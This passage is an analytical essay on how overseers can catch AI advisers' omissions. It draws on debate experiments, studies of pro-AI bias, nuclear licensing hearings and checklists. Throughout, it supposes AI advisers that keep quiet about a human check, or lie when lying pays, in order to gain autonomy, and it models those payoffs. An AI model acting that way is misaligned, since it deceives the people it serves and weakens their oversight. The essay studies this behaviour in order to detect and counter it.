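These designs measure how well a judge can choose between two answers when one is right and has a defender. They can't show whether anyone would have mentioned a better answer that was missing from the list. Michael and colleagues could have assigned both debaters wrong answers and counted how often the judge discovered that the right answer was missing. With λ = 0, each debater would still have had little reason to help the judge.

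The debaters in both experiments also had no stake in the outcome beyond their scores. No AI system gains or loses authority when a judge decides whether a blurred digit is an 8 or why a character in a story left a spaceship. This gave the experimenters good control over the debaters' incentives, but it meant they could not learn how a debater behaves when winning would mean losing something it values.

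Even in the New York experiment, the two debaters' scores did not add up to a constant. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. Each scored −1 if the judge ended at 50 percent, but if she ended at 90 percent for one answer, the debaters scored −0.15 and −3.32, an average of −1.74. Two debaters who met often and regularly switched sides would therefore both have had higher average scores if they had left every judge undecided. Michael and colleagues also ranked the debaters against each other, which gave the debaters a reason to compete, and the judges' accuracy suggests that they did.

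*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, an online forum post, describes a drawback of letting debaters answer freely, as the 2018 proposal does. In its example, somebody asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice answers 4, while Bob ignores the question and offers a convincing plan for making the world safer. A judge who cares about consequences may reward Bob to encourage more answers like his. With very capable debaters, the winning answer might rarely have much to do with the question. One commenter objected that the judge could use Bob's plan and still mark 4 as the correct answer.

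The post concludes that fixed answers would solve this problem in practice, but might be unsafe if the only safe response is to point out a misunderstanding in the question. The director's choice between two plans contains such a misunderstanding, and nobody can correct it if she forbids any other answer. Allowing any answer would let a debater bring up the sign-off, but it would also let a debater that wants to distract her raise whatever it thinks she will find most exciting.

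### Honest advisers with something to protect

An honest adviser's payoff can still include λ. Suppose the cabinet adviser is honest and has a λ of 2. It can truthfully argue that its cabinets are cheaper and that the robot breaks down too often. If the director doesn't ask about the sign-off, the adviser can then lose the debate without mentioning the argument that would probably have won it.

The debate method offers her little protection here, because neither adviser is telling lies that the other could refute. Irving and colleagues would also let the judge penalise an agent if its rival shows that it has been misleading. In the hospital, that rival is the robot adviser, which would lose its own contract if it explained what the cabinet adviser had left out. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still be free to choose which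 true points to present even when the verdict is correct.

The director might ask each adviser whether it favours greater AI autonomy. Even an honest adviser could wrongly deny it, because training might have left it with an inclination it had no way of noticing. Researchers have to compare the behaviour of many models to find out whether they have such inclinations.

### Tilts that many models share

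In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the two descriptions of each item when asked, for example, to recommend one of the products. The models saw every pair in both orders and weren't told who had written which description. The researchers also asked people to choose between the human-written descriptions and versions by GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5.

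| Item | Writer of the AI version | AI version chosen by models | AI version chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people is weak, because only 13 research assistants took part, and the models are now old. Still, the difference on products is very large. Poor human writing is unlikely to explain it fully, since professionals often write product descriptions, as Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al*. They were replying to Yu (2025), whose letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* questions whether the models were responding to AI authorship at all. No description carried a label, so the models may just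 have favoured a style.

A hospital probably couldn't avoid the problem by taking its advisers from different companies, because the models share a preference for AI-written text rather than each preferring only its own. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using Laurito and colleagues' data. He calculated how often each model should choose its own text, given that text's popularity with all the models and the model's general preference for AI text. Across 21,828 choices, models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

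This could harm the hospital's pharmacists even if no model cared about autonomy. Suppose they write a memo themselves in favour of the sign-off, while AI systems draft the two automation plans. If the director has another AI system pick the most promising proposals for her to read, that system may leave out the memo because of its style.

A bias towards AI as a subject is closer to the hospital advisers' supposed interest. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 100 questions about investments, study, careers and new businesses. The questions did not mention AI, and each asked for the model's top five recommendations. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place, with rates for individual models ranging from 57 to 86 percent. It was in nearly every list about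 study or new businesses, 61 percent of those about careers and 41 percent of those about investments.

Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, and recommending it may well be good advice. The questions also asked for the current "top" or "most promising" choices, and that wording seems to make models recommend AI more often. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore ran two further tests that compared the models' answers with official records.

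In the first test, the researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs in the United States with 1,002 other jobs of the same occupation, state, industry and pay level, and had the models estimate the salaries. The models' estimates were 11 percent too high for AI jobs and 3.5 percent too high for the others. In 495 pairs, the researchers swapped the job titles and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10 percent, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7 percent more. In the second test, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates particular college programmes had awarded. They overestimated AI programmes by about 28 percent more than similar computing programmes. The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models in both tests.

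These are good tests of whether models overrate AI, but they provide little evidence about whether models favour greater autonomy for it. Recommending a degree in machine learning is not the same as proposing that software take over anyone's decisions. Trabelsi and colleagues cite work that is closer to this question. In a 2025 study by Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Bo, Mok and Anderson compared how models treat algorithms and human experts in a 2026 study, and described the models' biases as inconsistent. If the biases vary that much, two AI advisers might not have the same one.

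Models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

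Chance is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and unrelated people would also agree on those. Chen and colleagues found more variety when they had different models look for errors in AI-written answers. The models often went wrong on different items, and a perfect judge who accepted the right verdict whenever either of two models gave it would have made between 18 and 77 percent fewer errors than the better model alone. The two findings are compatible, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues counted how often a second model got right what the first had missed.

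That second quantity matters more to the director. Suppose each adviser overlooks one serious problem in ten. If their oversights are independent, both miss the same problem one time in a hundred. If the second adviser misses half of what the first misses, both miss it five times in a hundred. A rival adviser still helps, but much less than the director might expect if she assumed that two companies' models were independent.

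### Telling a preference from a blind spot

A shared bias towards autonomy can keep the option of retaining the director's sign-off out of a debate in two ways. In a shared omission, the advisers know that she could keep it but don't mention this because they prefer that she give it up. In shared ignorance, which doesn't involve λ, their training data contains so many enthusiastic accounts of automation that neither adviser thinks of keeping a human check.

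Knowing where a model's tilt came from does not show whether it is a false belief or a preference for an outcome, because training data can produce either. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the tilt they found, including enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data, instructions that tell models they are AI assistants, and training on people's ratings, which may reward ambitious answers. They did not test any of these. Their salary results look more like a mistaken belief than a preference, since a model that overestimates the salary for an AI job may be giving its honest estimate.

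An experiment based on the payoff model could separate the two. Researchers would first check that each adviser knows the sign-off could stay, then raise the debate reward for mentioning it. An adviser that was staying silent to protect autonomy should speak up once the reward passed the threshold, while one that had never connected the sign-off with the director's decision might not change. The test is imperfect because a bigger reward might also make an adviser search its knowledge harder.

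A second comparison would help test whether lack of effort explains the omission. In one version of the case, both plans would remove a pharmacist's check, and in another, an equally useful check by an older machine. If the advisers mentioned losing the machine's check but not the pharmacist's, lack of effort would be a poor explanation. They might still have learned from their training data that people find human checks old-fashioned, so the researchers would need several such pairs, with different people and machines.

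Laurito and colleagues studied choices between descriptions, Trabelsi and colleagues studied recommendations and estimates, and Kim and colleagues studied wrong answers. None of these studies tested rival advisers who knew a relevant fact about AI autonomy and had the chance to leave it out, so none could have shown a shared omission about autonomy. They do make it harder to assume that advisers from different companies will have unrelated leanings.

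### Rival companies and their models

Some leaders of companies that build AI models have publicly discussed how much autonomy AI should have. On November 25, 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expect humanity to hand decision-making power to AI far more capable than people, and think that in many cases it should. The article cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

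Amodei disputed the Axios article. As Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that AI governing a society differs from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its article.

Wang and Altman had something to gain by speaking, because a company that promises to keep people in charge may win the trust of customers, voters and regulators, especially if they have begun to doubt a rival. Small cigarette makers had a similar motive when they frightened smokers and then offered their own brands as safer. Axios also had a reason to publish what Anthropic's employees thought, because it sells news and not AI models.

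But the companies were arguing about who should govern society, and an AI company loses few current sales by opposing rule by machines. It might lose a contract by telling a hospital to keep its pharmacist, and its competitors would have no more reason to give that advice, since they also sell systems that take over people's tasks. Amodei's distinction seems to put the pharmacy on the same side as the self-driving car. Companies can therefore disagree publicly about the largest questions of AI autonomy while none of them raises the ordinary ones that come up in a sale.

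Wang or Altman might speak because a company can gain customers when people lose trust in a rival, but that motive does not apply to their models. A model's inclinations come from training, and its developer may have reasons to push them either way. A company that fears a scandal would want its model to point out the risks of removing human checks, while one that earns more when customers delegate more might be content with a model that seldom mentions them. An executive's public statements about human control are therefore weak evidence of what the company's model would tell the hospital director without being asked.

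Training a model not to undermine oversight would not solve her problem either. If she removes the sign-off because nobody told her she could keep it, she has made the decision herself, and her advisers have not resisted her or disobeyed an instruction. For an adviser to mention keeping the sign-off, a developer would have to train its model to volunteer options that keep people in control, even when the model's own proposal would lose as a result.

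## Neutral inquirers who examine what nobody contests

A neutral inquirer is someone assigned to investigate a question who gains nothing from either answer. Suppose the hospital director borrows an auditor from another hospital to study the pharmacy before she chooses between the robot and the cabinets. He could look for an option that her advisers have no incentive to raise because it would lose them the contract.

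The auditor chooses his own questions and gathers his own evidence, unlike an umpire, who rules on the points the players dispute using what they show him. He can ask what the pharmacist's sign-off achieves and whether it has to end. If he spent a weekend in the pharmacy, he would probably see somebody from the hospice borrowing drugs, and he could call the hospital's engineer to find out how much weight the floor can bear. He can also recommend a third plan, since nobody has confined him to the first two.

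Judges in much of continental Europe have some of these powers under inquisitorial procedure. They question witnesses themselves and decide which evidence to call for, while American judges mostly leave that to the parties. But since 1957, American law has required the federal nuclear regulator to hold hearings even on reactors that nobody opposes, and people have argued for most of that time about whether those hearings achieve anything.

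### A reactor in Michigan

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsibility for both promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. Two years later a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, then a novel kind of reactor, at Newport, Michigan. A panel of outside experts told the AEC that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

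The utilities wanted their permit and the AEC wanted the industry to grow, so neither had a reason to publicise the panel's doubts. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the state of Michigan, and offered it only in confidence to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The AEC's chairman planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony while his staff were still reviewing the application. In August 1956 the AEC issued a provisional permit by three votes to one. Several labour unions filed objections, and in October the AEC allowed opponents to intervene in the case and released the full report. An opponent did bring the report into the open, but only after the AEC had issued the permit.

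*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023) traces the mandatory hearing to this case. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to "do its business out of doors". In 1957 Congress made the expert panel's reports public and required a hearing on every application to build or run a power reactor, whether or not anybody objected. Congressional staff expected an unopposed hearing to take about a day. In 1962 Congress limited the requirement to construction permits, because holding hearings at both stages had made licensing too much like a court case.

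### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

If nobody opposes an application, somebody else has to question it. From 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission had small hearing boards, which included technical experts, for this purpose. By 1970 its rules required the boards to check for themselves whether the staff had properly reviewed a reactor's safety. But the boards were to consider environmental harm only if a party raised it, so they would not consider damage to a river if the utility, the staff and any objectors all failed to mention it.

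A federal appeals court struck down that rule in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971). The court held that the new National Environmental Policy Act required the AEC to take the initiative and not "simply to sit back, like an umpire, and resolve adversary contentions". It thought it unrealistic to expect that an opponent with enough information, energy and money would always appear. It also quoted another court's 1965 ruling that the Federal Power Commission, which regulated dams and power lines, could not protect the public as an "umpire blandly calling balls and strikes".

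In its *Memorandum and Order* (2005), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, explained how closely the boards had to look. On any issue that a party contested, a board had to judge the evidence afresh. On everything else, it was to take an independent "hard look" and decide whether the staff had done an adequate review and reached findings with reasonable support in logic and fact. A board could question witnesses, demand more information, attach conditions to a permit or refuse it, but it was not to repeat the staff's work or supply evidence of its own.

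The NRC had a practical reason for this limit, since a board of a few people could not repeat all of the staff's work. One applicant estimated that the staff had spent about 7,500 hours on a draft safety report for its site and 12,000 on a draft environmental statement, to which 42 experts contributed.

The limit also made the boards weaker than the hospital's auditor. They could choose their questions but had to get the answers from the applicant and from the staff, who had already recommended the permit. A probation officer who depends on the prosecutor's file has much the same problem.

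### What the hearings cost

In 2007 an NRC task force called for Congress to abolish the mandatory hearing. It argued that the regulator no longer promoted nuclear power, that newer laws had opened its records to the public, and that the expert panel now published its reviews. Most of the commissioners agreed, but one, Gregory Jaczko, opposed the change because he thought the hearings played a "pivotal" part in overseeing safety. The NRC sent Congress a draft bill in 2008, but Congress did not pass it. In the meantime the commissioners took over most of the hearings from the boards.

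Bowen and colleagues describe the hearing on two reactors planned for Turkey Point in Florida. It took place on December 12, 2017, about a year after the staff had finished their reviews. Presentations by the staff and the utility took up about three of its roughly four and a half hours. One commissioner asked whether the staff had been cautious enough in assuming that the sea would rise by one foot. He also asked how Turkey Point had come first in the second round of the utility's site selection when it had not taken part in the first. An inquirer should ask such questions because a utility defending its site gains nothing by raising them.

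NRC technical staff spent 5,591 hours on that hearing, compared with about 89,000 on the safety and environmental reviews. For a smaller reactor, Kairos Power's Hermes 1 in Tennessee, the Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives NRC estimates of about 1,500 staff hours to prepare for the hearing and 18,000 for the whole review. By these figures, the hearing took between 6 and 8 percent as much staff time as the review. Applicants pay for much of that time and probably spend about as much again on their own preparation.

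The delay hearings cause may matter more than the hours they take. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for nuclear research, found that the hearings typically added four to seven months to licensing. Bowen and colleagues imagine a utility that builds twenty reactors of one design and needs a hearing for each. At six months per hearing, the delays would add up to ten years.

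### What the hearings changed

The Breakthrough Institute says the hearings have never led to findings different from the staff's. Bowen and colleagues agree that, in the disputed cases they examined, nobody presiding over a hearing rejected the conclusions the staff needed to issue a permit.

Nearly everyone who reports this wanted the hearings to end. The Breakthrough Institute campaigns for nuclear power and faster licensing. Burns chaired the NRC from 2015 to 2017, was one of the three commissioners who asked questions at the Turkey Point hearing, and now consults on nuclear law. Both of his co-authors have held fellowships at the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors. Ending the hearings would also save NRC staff time. Still, Burns's experience is a reason to take his view seriously, and he and his co-authors describe their opponents' examples in some detail.

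Those opponents have leanings too. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Union of Concerned Scientists, campaigning groups that often criticise the nuclear industry, told Congress in 2016 that the hearings had exposed weaknesses. Both groups, and a lawyer whose memo they cited, relied on three cases.

At Clinton, Illinois, the board complained that parts of the staff's review lacked enough technical information or "flow of logic" for it to judge whether the conclusions were reasonable. When the board pressed for more, the staff protested that the board was asking them to redo the review. The commissioners told the board that some of its demands went too far. The board eventually found the review adequate, and the NRC granted the permit.

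At North Anna, Virginia, the board's majority criticised a "paucity of analysis" of how the project would affect poor and minority communities. A dissenting judge thought the staff had not examined alternative sites in enough detail. The commissioners agreed with him that the published statement gave too little detail, but decided the work behind it was adequate. They let the permit stand and ordered the staff to explain such comparisons more fully in future.

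The Vogtle case in Georgia produced a licence condition. In an emergency, the reactors there depend on squib valves, which a small explosive charge opens. The NRC required a stricter programme for testing and monitoring these valves to be in place before anyone loaded fuel. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council, the commissioners had rejected the staff's evaluation. Bowen and colleagues reply that the staff had already planned a monitoring programme, that the expert panel had publicly recommended such a requirement, and that the commissioners could have imposed it without a hearing.

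They are probably right that the hearing did not discover the problem, but it is less clear that the commissioners would have acted without it. The commissioners have always been free to question their staff, but this is easy to put off when the applicant wants its licence and the staff have moved on to other work. The hearing set a time when they had to ask something. So the hearings produced one licence condition and at least one instruction to improve later work, although they did not reverse a decision.

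### What an empty record shows

Bowen and colleagues list sixteen permits and licences that the NRC issued after mandatory hearings over about twenty years. Because the list covers only issued ones, it could not include a refusal. But even if no hearing in that period changed an outcome, hearings might still change some. If they changed one outcome in six on average, there would be about a 5 percent chance of sixteen in a row with no change. Sixteen unchanged outcomes would therefore rule out frequent reversals but provide little evidence about rare ones.

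Even rare reversals could justify the cost of the hearings. At the $321 hourly rate the Breakthrough Institute uses, the staff's preparation for the Hermes hearing cost about $480,000. If the applicant spent the same, the total was just under $1 million. Hearings at that price would pay for themselves if one in a thousand prevented a $1 billion mistake, leaving aside the cost of delay. Sixteen hearings are too few to show whether the true rate is one in a thousand or zero.

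A useful inquirer might also find almost nothing because the prospect of being questioned makes other people more careful. Suppose the staff would leave a serious gap in one review out of 20 if nobody were going to question them. Because they expect questions from the commissioners, they find and close nine out of ten of those gaps beforehand. Only one review in 200 then reaches the hearings with a gap, so the hearings look nearly pointless. If the NRC abolished them, there would be ten times as many gaps. But the record would look the same if the staff would leave a gap in only one review out of 200 even without hearings.

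Some evidence suggests that the hearings affected work done outside them. After North Anna, the staff had orders to write fuller comparisons of sites, and any improvement would show up in later reviews as a hearing that found nothing to criticize. The staff also spent months before each hearing preparing testimony and answering the commissioners' written questions, which gave them a chance to notice their own mistakes. But they already knew that the expert panel would examine their work, that the public could read it and that an opponent might contest it, so one more check may not have made them much more careful.

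The case for dropping the hearing is strongest for repeated designs. Turkey Point was the fifth project to use the same type of reactor, so the staff, the expert panel and the commissioners had all examined the design several times. An inquirer has more to find in a new design. The NRC could have measured how much the prospect of a hearing improved reviews by choosing at random which reviews would face one, telling the staff in advance, and having outside engineers compare the finished work. It did not do this before it changed the system in 2026.

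### An early meeting in place of a late check

Congress passed a law in 2024 that set deadlines for some reactor reviews, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to streamline its hearings. The agency responded with two measures.

The first was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, a rule that took effect on May 15, 2026. It removed the environmental findings that the AEC had added to its hearings after *Calvert Cliffs*. The NRC interprets that ruling as requiring only that a hearing treat environmental issues the same way as safety issues, which means a hearing that checks neither would comply. The NRC had deleted the list of required safety findings in 2007, so it concluded that it could delete the environmental ones too. The court did compare the two kinds of issue, but it did so to make the boards examine more, and it called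 independent review a crucial check on the staff.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) followed on June 8. The law still requires a hearing but does not specify what should happen at it, so the NRC replaced the late check of the staff's work with a public meeting near the proposed site. The meeting takes place about 30 days after the NRC accepts a complete application for review. An NRC facilitator runs it, the staff explain the project and the review, and members of the public can raise concerns.

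The meeting lets local people speak, which they could not do at a mandatory hearing under the old system. Someone who lives beside the site may know about a flood that neither the utility nor the staff has heard of. But the staff have barely begun their review by then, so nobody can check it, and the people who attend will raise only what they know and think worth saying. If the hospital director held an open meeting before asking for plans, the pharmacists would probably come and defend their sign-off, but the hospice might not hear about it. The meeting would also be too early to catch anything troubling that the advisers later put into both plans.

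The NRC says a further formal check on the staff is unnecessary, partly because the staff consult the expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, as needed. But the House has passed a bill that would let the committee decline to review matters it considers unworthy of its attention, and would direct it towards issues that are new and important for safety. The committee may find more problems this way if it chooses well, but if it reviews less, its existence becomes a weaker reason to end the formal check.

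The House passed that bill together with the *Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act* (2025), which would abolish the mandatory hearing but still let people with an affected interest request one. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, notes that a House committee unanimously approved six nuclear bills in September 2026, covering mandatory hearings among other subjects. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills to Advance American Nuclear Energy* announced on November 9 that all six had passed the House.

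Some nuclear measures moved faster as part of a much wider bill on energy permits. In its *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, dated November 8, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance welcomed the recent addition of several nuclear bills to the wider bill. Congress approved it and sent it to the president at the start of December, as Patel (2026) reported in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*. If the hearings act is among the additions, the president's signature will end the 1957 requirement, and the NRC will no longer have to hold even the early meeting. Otherwise the act still needs to pass the Senate.

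### Why one inquirer may search less than two advocates

An inquirer who has no stake in the answer may have little reason to look for it. Dewatripont and Tirole base their case for advocates on this problem.

Suppose the hospital is reviewing the pharmacy's opening hours. There may be good evidence for longer hours and good evidence for shorter ones. Looking for each kind takes effort worth $1,000 and has a 25 percent chance of success. If only one kind turns up, the director changes the hours accordingly. If neither turns up, or if both do and cancel out, she leaves the hours alone. She can't see how hard anybody has looked, so she can tie pay only to her decision.

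She first considers hiring one investigator to make both searches at the same time. She can't reward him for leaving the hours alone, because he could then earn the money by doing nothing. So she pays him only if the hours change, and pays the same for a change in either direction.

This gives him little incentive to make the second search. One search gives him a 25 percent chance of causing a change, and two raise it to only 37.5 percent, because the second sometimes cancels out the first. The second search adds 12.5 percentage points, so she has to offer $8,000 for a change to make it worth $1,000 of effort. On average she pays 37.5 percent of $8,000, or $3,000, for $2,000 worth of work.

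Suppose she hires two advocates, one for longer hours and one for shorter, and pays each only if that advocate's side wins. An advocate who searches has an 18.75 percent chance of winning, since the search must succeed and the opponent's must fail, while one who doesn't search has no chance. A prize of about $5,333 is enough to make searching worthwhile. Each advocate then costs her $1,000 on average, so she gets both searches for $2,000.

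If x is the chance that a search succeeds and K is the cost of the effort, one investigator costs her an average of

2K(1 − x) / (1 − 2x),

while two advocates cost 2K. The difference grows as the searches become more likely to succeed, because they cancel out more often.

| Chance that each search succeeds | Average pay for one investigator | Average pay for two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,250 | $2,000 |
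| 25% | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 40% | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 50% | No payment is large enough | $2,000 |

The investigator in this example has no preference between longer and shorter hours, but he prefers either to no change. A fixed salary would remove that preference, but also his financial reason to search. Real inquirers have other reasons to work, such as professional pride, and an employer can often check their notes or repeat part of their work. The more the director can do this, the less advantage advocates have.

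The advocates also look only for evidence that could help them win, so neither of the director's two advisers would look into the sign-off. Even a half-hearted auditor would be more likely to bring it up. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument is a reason to leave disputed questions to advocates and have the inquirer spend time on the questions nobody disputes. Under the NRC's 2005 order, boards did the opposite. They made their own judgment on issues that opponents had contested and gave a lighter review to issues nobody had raised. This was a sensible way to save time, but it meant the boards put the least effort into the issues where they could have found something that all sides had left out.

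### Experiments with the two procedures

In the stabbing-case experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker, only the losing partisans searched noticeably harder than the neutral students, so it gives little support to the fear that neutral inquirers will be lazy. But students in a short experiment have less chance to become lazy than officials with long careers.

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared the procedures more directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. Participants played the parties to a dispute and the person deciding it, and one party knew a fact that would damage its own case. The parties controlled the questioning in the adversarial version, and the decision maker controlled it in the inquisitorial version. Adversarial questioning was better at exposing the hidden fact when the other party had some hint of it, but inquisitorial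 questioning was better when only the party hiding it knew anything about it.

The hint matters because an opponent with a motive to ask still has to know what to ask about. In the hospital case, both advisers know about the sign-off, but neither has a motive to ask about it. Neither experiment tested a case like that, because in both an opponent stood to gain from any damaging fact.

A small change to the law students' experiment would be enough to test this. The experimenters could add a fact that reduced both partisans' pay if the judge heard it, such as proof that a third man had started the fight and that both clients had lied about him. They could compare how often the judge learned of it from two partisans, from one neutral student on a fixed fee, and from all three together. The partisans would probably keep quiet, but it is much harder to guess how often the neutral student would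 buy the fact when nothing in the dispute pointed to it.

### An AI inquirer built from the advocates' model

The director may find it cheaper to use an AI system as her inquirer than to borrow an auditor. She could start a third copy of the model behind her two advisers and tell it that it is neutral. That instruction would remove the copy's reason to favour the robot or the cabinets, but not any inclination towards AI autonomy that training may have given the model.

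The third copy could even be less forthcoming than its rivals. In the variant where only the robot works less well with the sign-off, a cabinet adviser that cares half as much about autonomy as about winning (λ = 0.5) speaks up in order to win. An inquirer with the same λ has no debate to win. Speaking would only cost it autonomy, so on these payoffs it stays silent however small λ is. To change that, its training would have to reward it for reporting relevant omissions. If a report lowers the chance of greater autonomy by Δg, the reward b must satisfy

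b > λΔg.

In the original case, where the director would reject both plans once she knew, Δg is 1 and b must exceed λ. Nobody knows the value of λ for a real model, or whether it is zero.

If the model is honest, the director gets some protection by asking it for every serious option, because it would mislead her if it gave her a list it knew to be incomplete. But honesty covers only what the model knows. It could spend its effort comparing robots, never consider whether the pharmacist might stay, and write an honest report that leaves out the sign-off. Dewatripont and Tirole's worry about effort therefore applies to AI inquirers too, but an inclination from training could also affect where an AI inquirer looks without its noticing.

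The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar weakness when it both promoted reactors and judged their safety. Congress eventually gave those jobs to separate agencies. Separate copies of one model are less independent than those agencies, because the copies share everything they learned in training, including their blind spots. A model from another company is only a somewhat better choice, since models from different companies share some leanings and many mistakes.

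The director can test an inquirer's neutrality without determining its goals. Her staff could write 200 pairs of plans in which both plans share a flaw. In half of the pairs, both plans would remove a useful check by a person without mentioning it, and in the other half, an equally useful check by a machine. She would then count how many removals of each kind the inquirer reported.

| Removals of a machine's check reported, out of 100 | Removals of a person's check reported, out of 100 | Likely interpretation |
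|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88 | Careful, with no clear tilt |
| 90 | 60 | Careful, but tilted against human checks |
| 60 | 60 | No clear tilt, but careless |

Unlike the NRC's hearings, this test would produce an informative record, because the director would know how many flaws the plans contained. But the inquirer might recognise the invented plans and take more care with them than with real ones, and the director's staff could plant only the kinds of omission they had thought of.

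A human inquirer avoids the problem of a shared model but may have other leanings. An auditor who trained as a pharmacist may overrate sign-offs, and one who hopes to work for a robot maker may underrate them. If he uses an AI system to read the hospital's records, its leanings can also affect what he sees, so he would do better to write down his questions before consulting it and to read some of the records himself. He should still spend a weekend in the pharmacy, since the loans to the hospice may not appear in any record.

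## Checklists and direct questions

Even if the hospital director can't borrow an auditor, she can ask her two advisers an auditor's questions herself. A checklist is a list of questions that she sets before hearing any arguments and that every adviser must answer about every plan.

### What a direct question changes

Until somebody mentions the pharmacist's sign-off, each adviser can keep it out of the debate by talking about other things. If the director asks, "Could we keep the pharmacist's sign-off?", an adviser has to say yes, refuse to answer, or lie.

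Refusing to answer gains the adviser little, because once the director has asked about the sign-off, she can draw the sceptical inference and treat a refusal as a yes. In the simplest version of the case, the adviser then gets 0 whether it refuses or tells her, instead of the 0.5 it expects while the sign-off stays hidden.

Lying may still be profitable. Suppose the buyer catches one lie in five, and a caught liar loses the contract and pays a penalty F. Lying then earns an average of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2F, which is positive unless F is at least 2, twice the value of winning the contract. Few buyers can impose a penalty that large.

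If the director asks whether the sign-off could stay, an honest adviser that answers has to tell her the truth, however much it cares about AI autonomy. A payment for speaking up would have to outweigh that interest, but a direct question doesn't have to. She also needs only one honest adviser, because if she questions them separately and one admits that the sign-off could stay, she can read the plans and see who is right.

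An adviser sometimes has an innocent reason for refusing to answer, such as owing someone confidentiality or not knowing the answer. But an adviser that deliberately avoided checking can also truthfully say "I haven't checked", so she should follow that reply by asking what it would need to find out.

### Who writes the list

Suppose the director asks her advisers to help draft the checklist. Both suggest good questions about cost, speed and breakdowns, but neither suggests one about the sign-off. The advisers could also narrow a question she had thought of herself, changing "Which checks would end?" to "Does the plan meet the legal rules on dispensing?" She therefore has to settle the list before they can influence it. A fixed list also prevents the advisers from objecting that a question is irrelevant to their own plans, since everyone has to answer it.

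American environmental law has used a list like this since 1970. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law behind the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling, a federal agency must write a statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. A rule from the Department of the Interior, printed in the Federal Register (2026), sets out the five subjects that the statement must cover:

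1. the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the action
2. the harmful effects that the agency cannot avoid
3. a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action
4. how short-term uses of the environment relate to its long-term productivity
5. any resources that the action would commit irreversibly

Rivals are most likely to leave out the no-action alternative. If two contractors are competing to build a road along different routes, neither gains by pointing out that the existing road is adequate. The agency has to consider that option anyway. Under the government's earlier rules, it had to do so even when a court or legislature had already ordered it to act, because doing nothing provides a baseline for judging the other options. The agency also had to account for what would realistically happen if it did not act. For example, if refusing permission for a railway would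 lead someone to build a road instead, the analysis had to include the resulting truck traffic.

NEPA does not tell an agency what to decide, so an agency can describe a less harmful option in detail and then reject it. Still, *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, reports many cases in which the process affected the decision.

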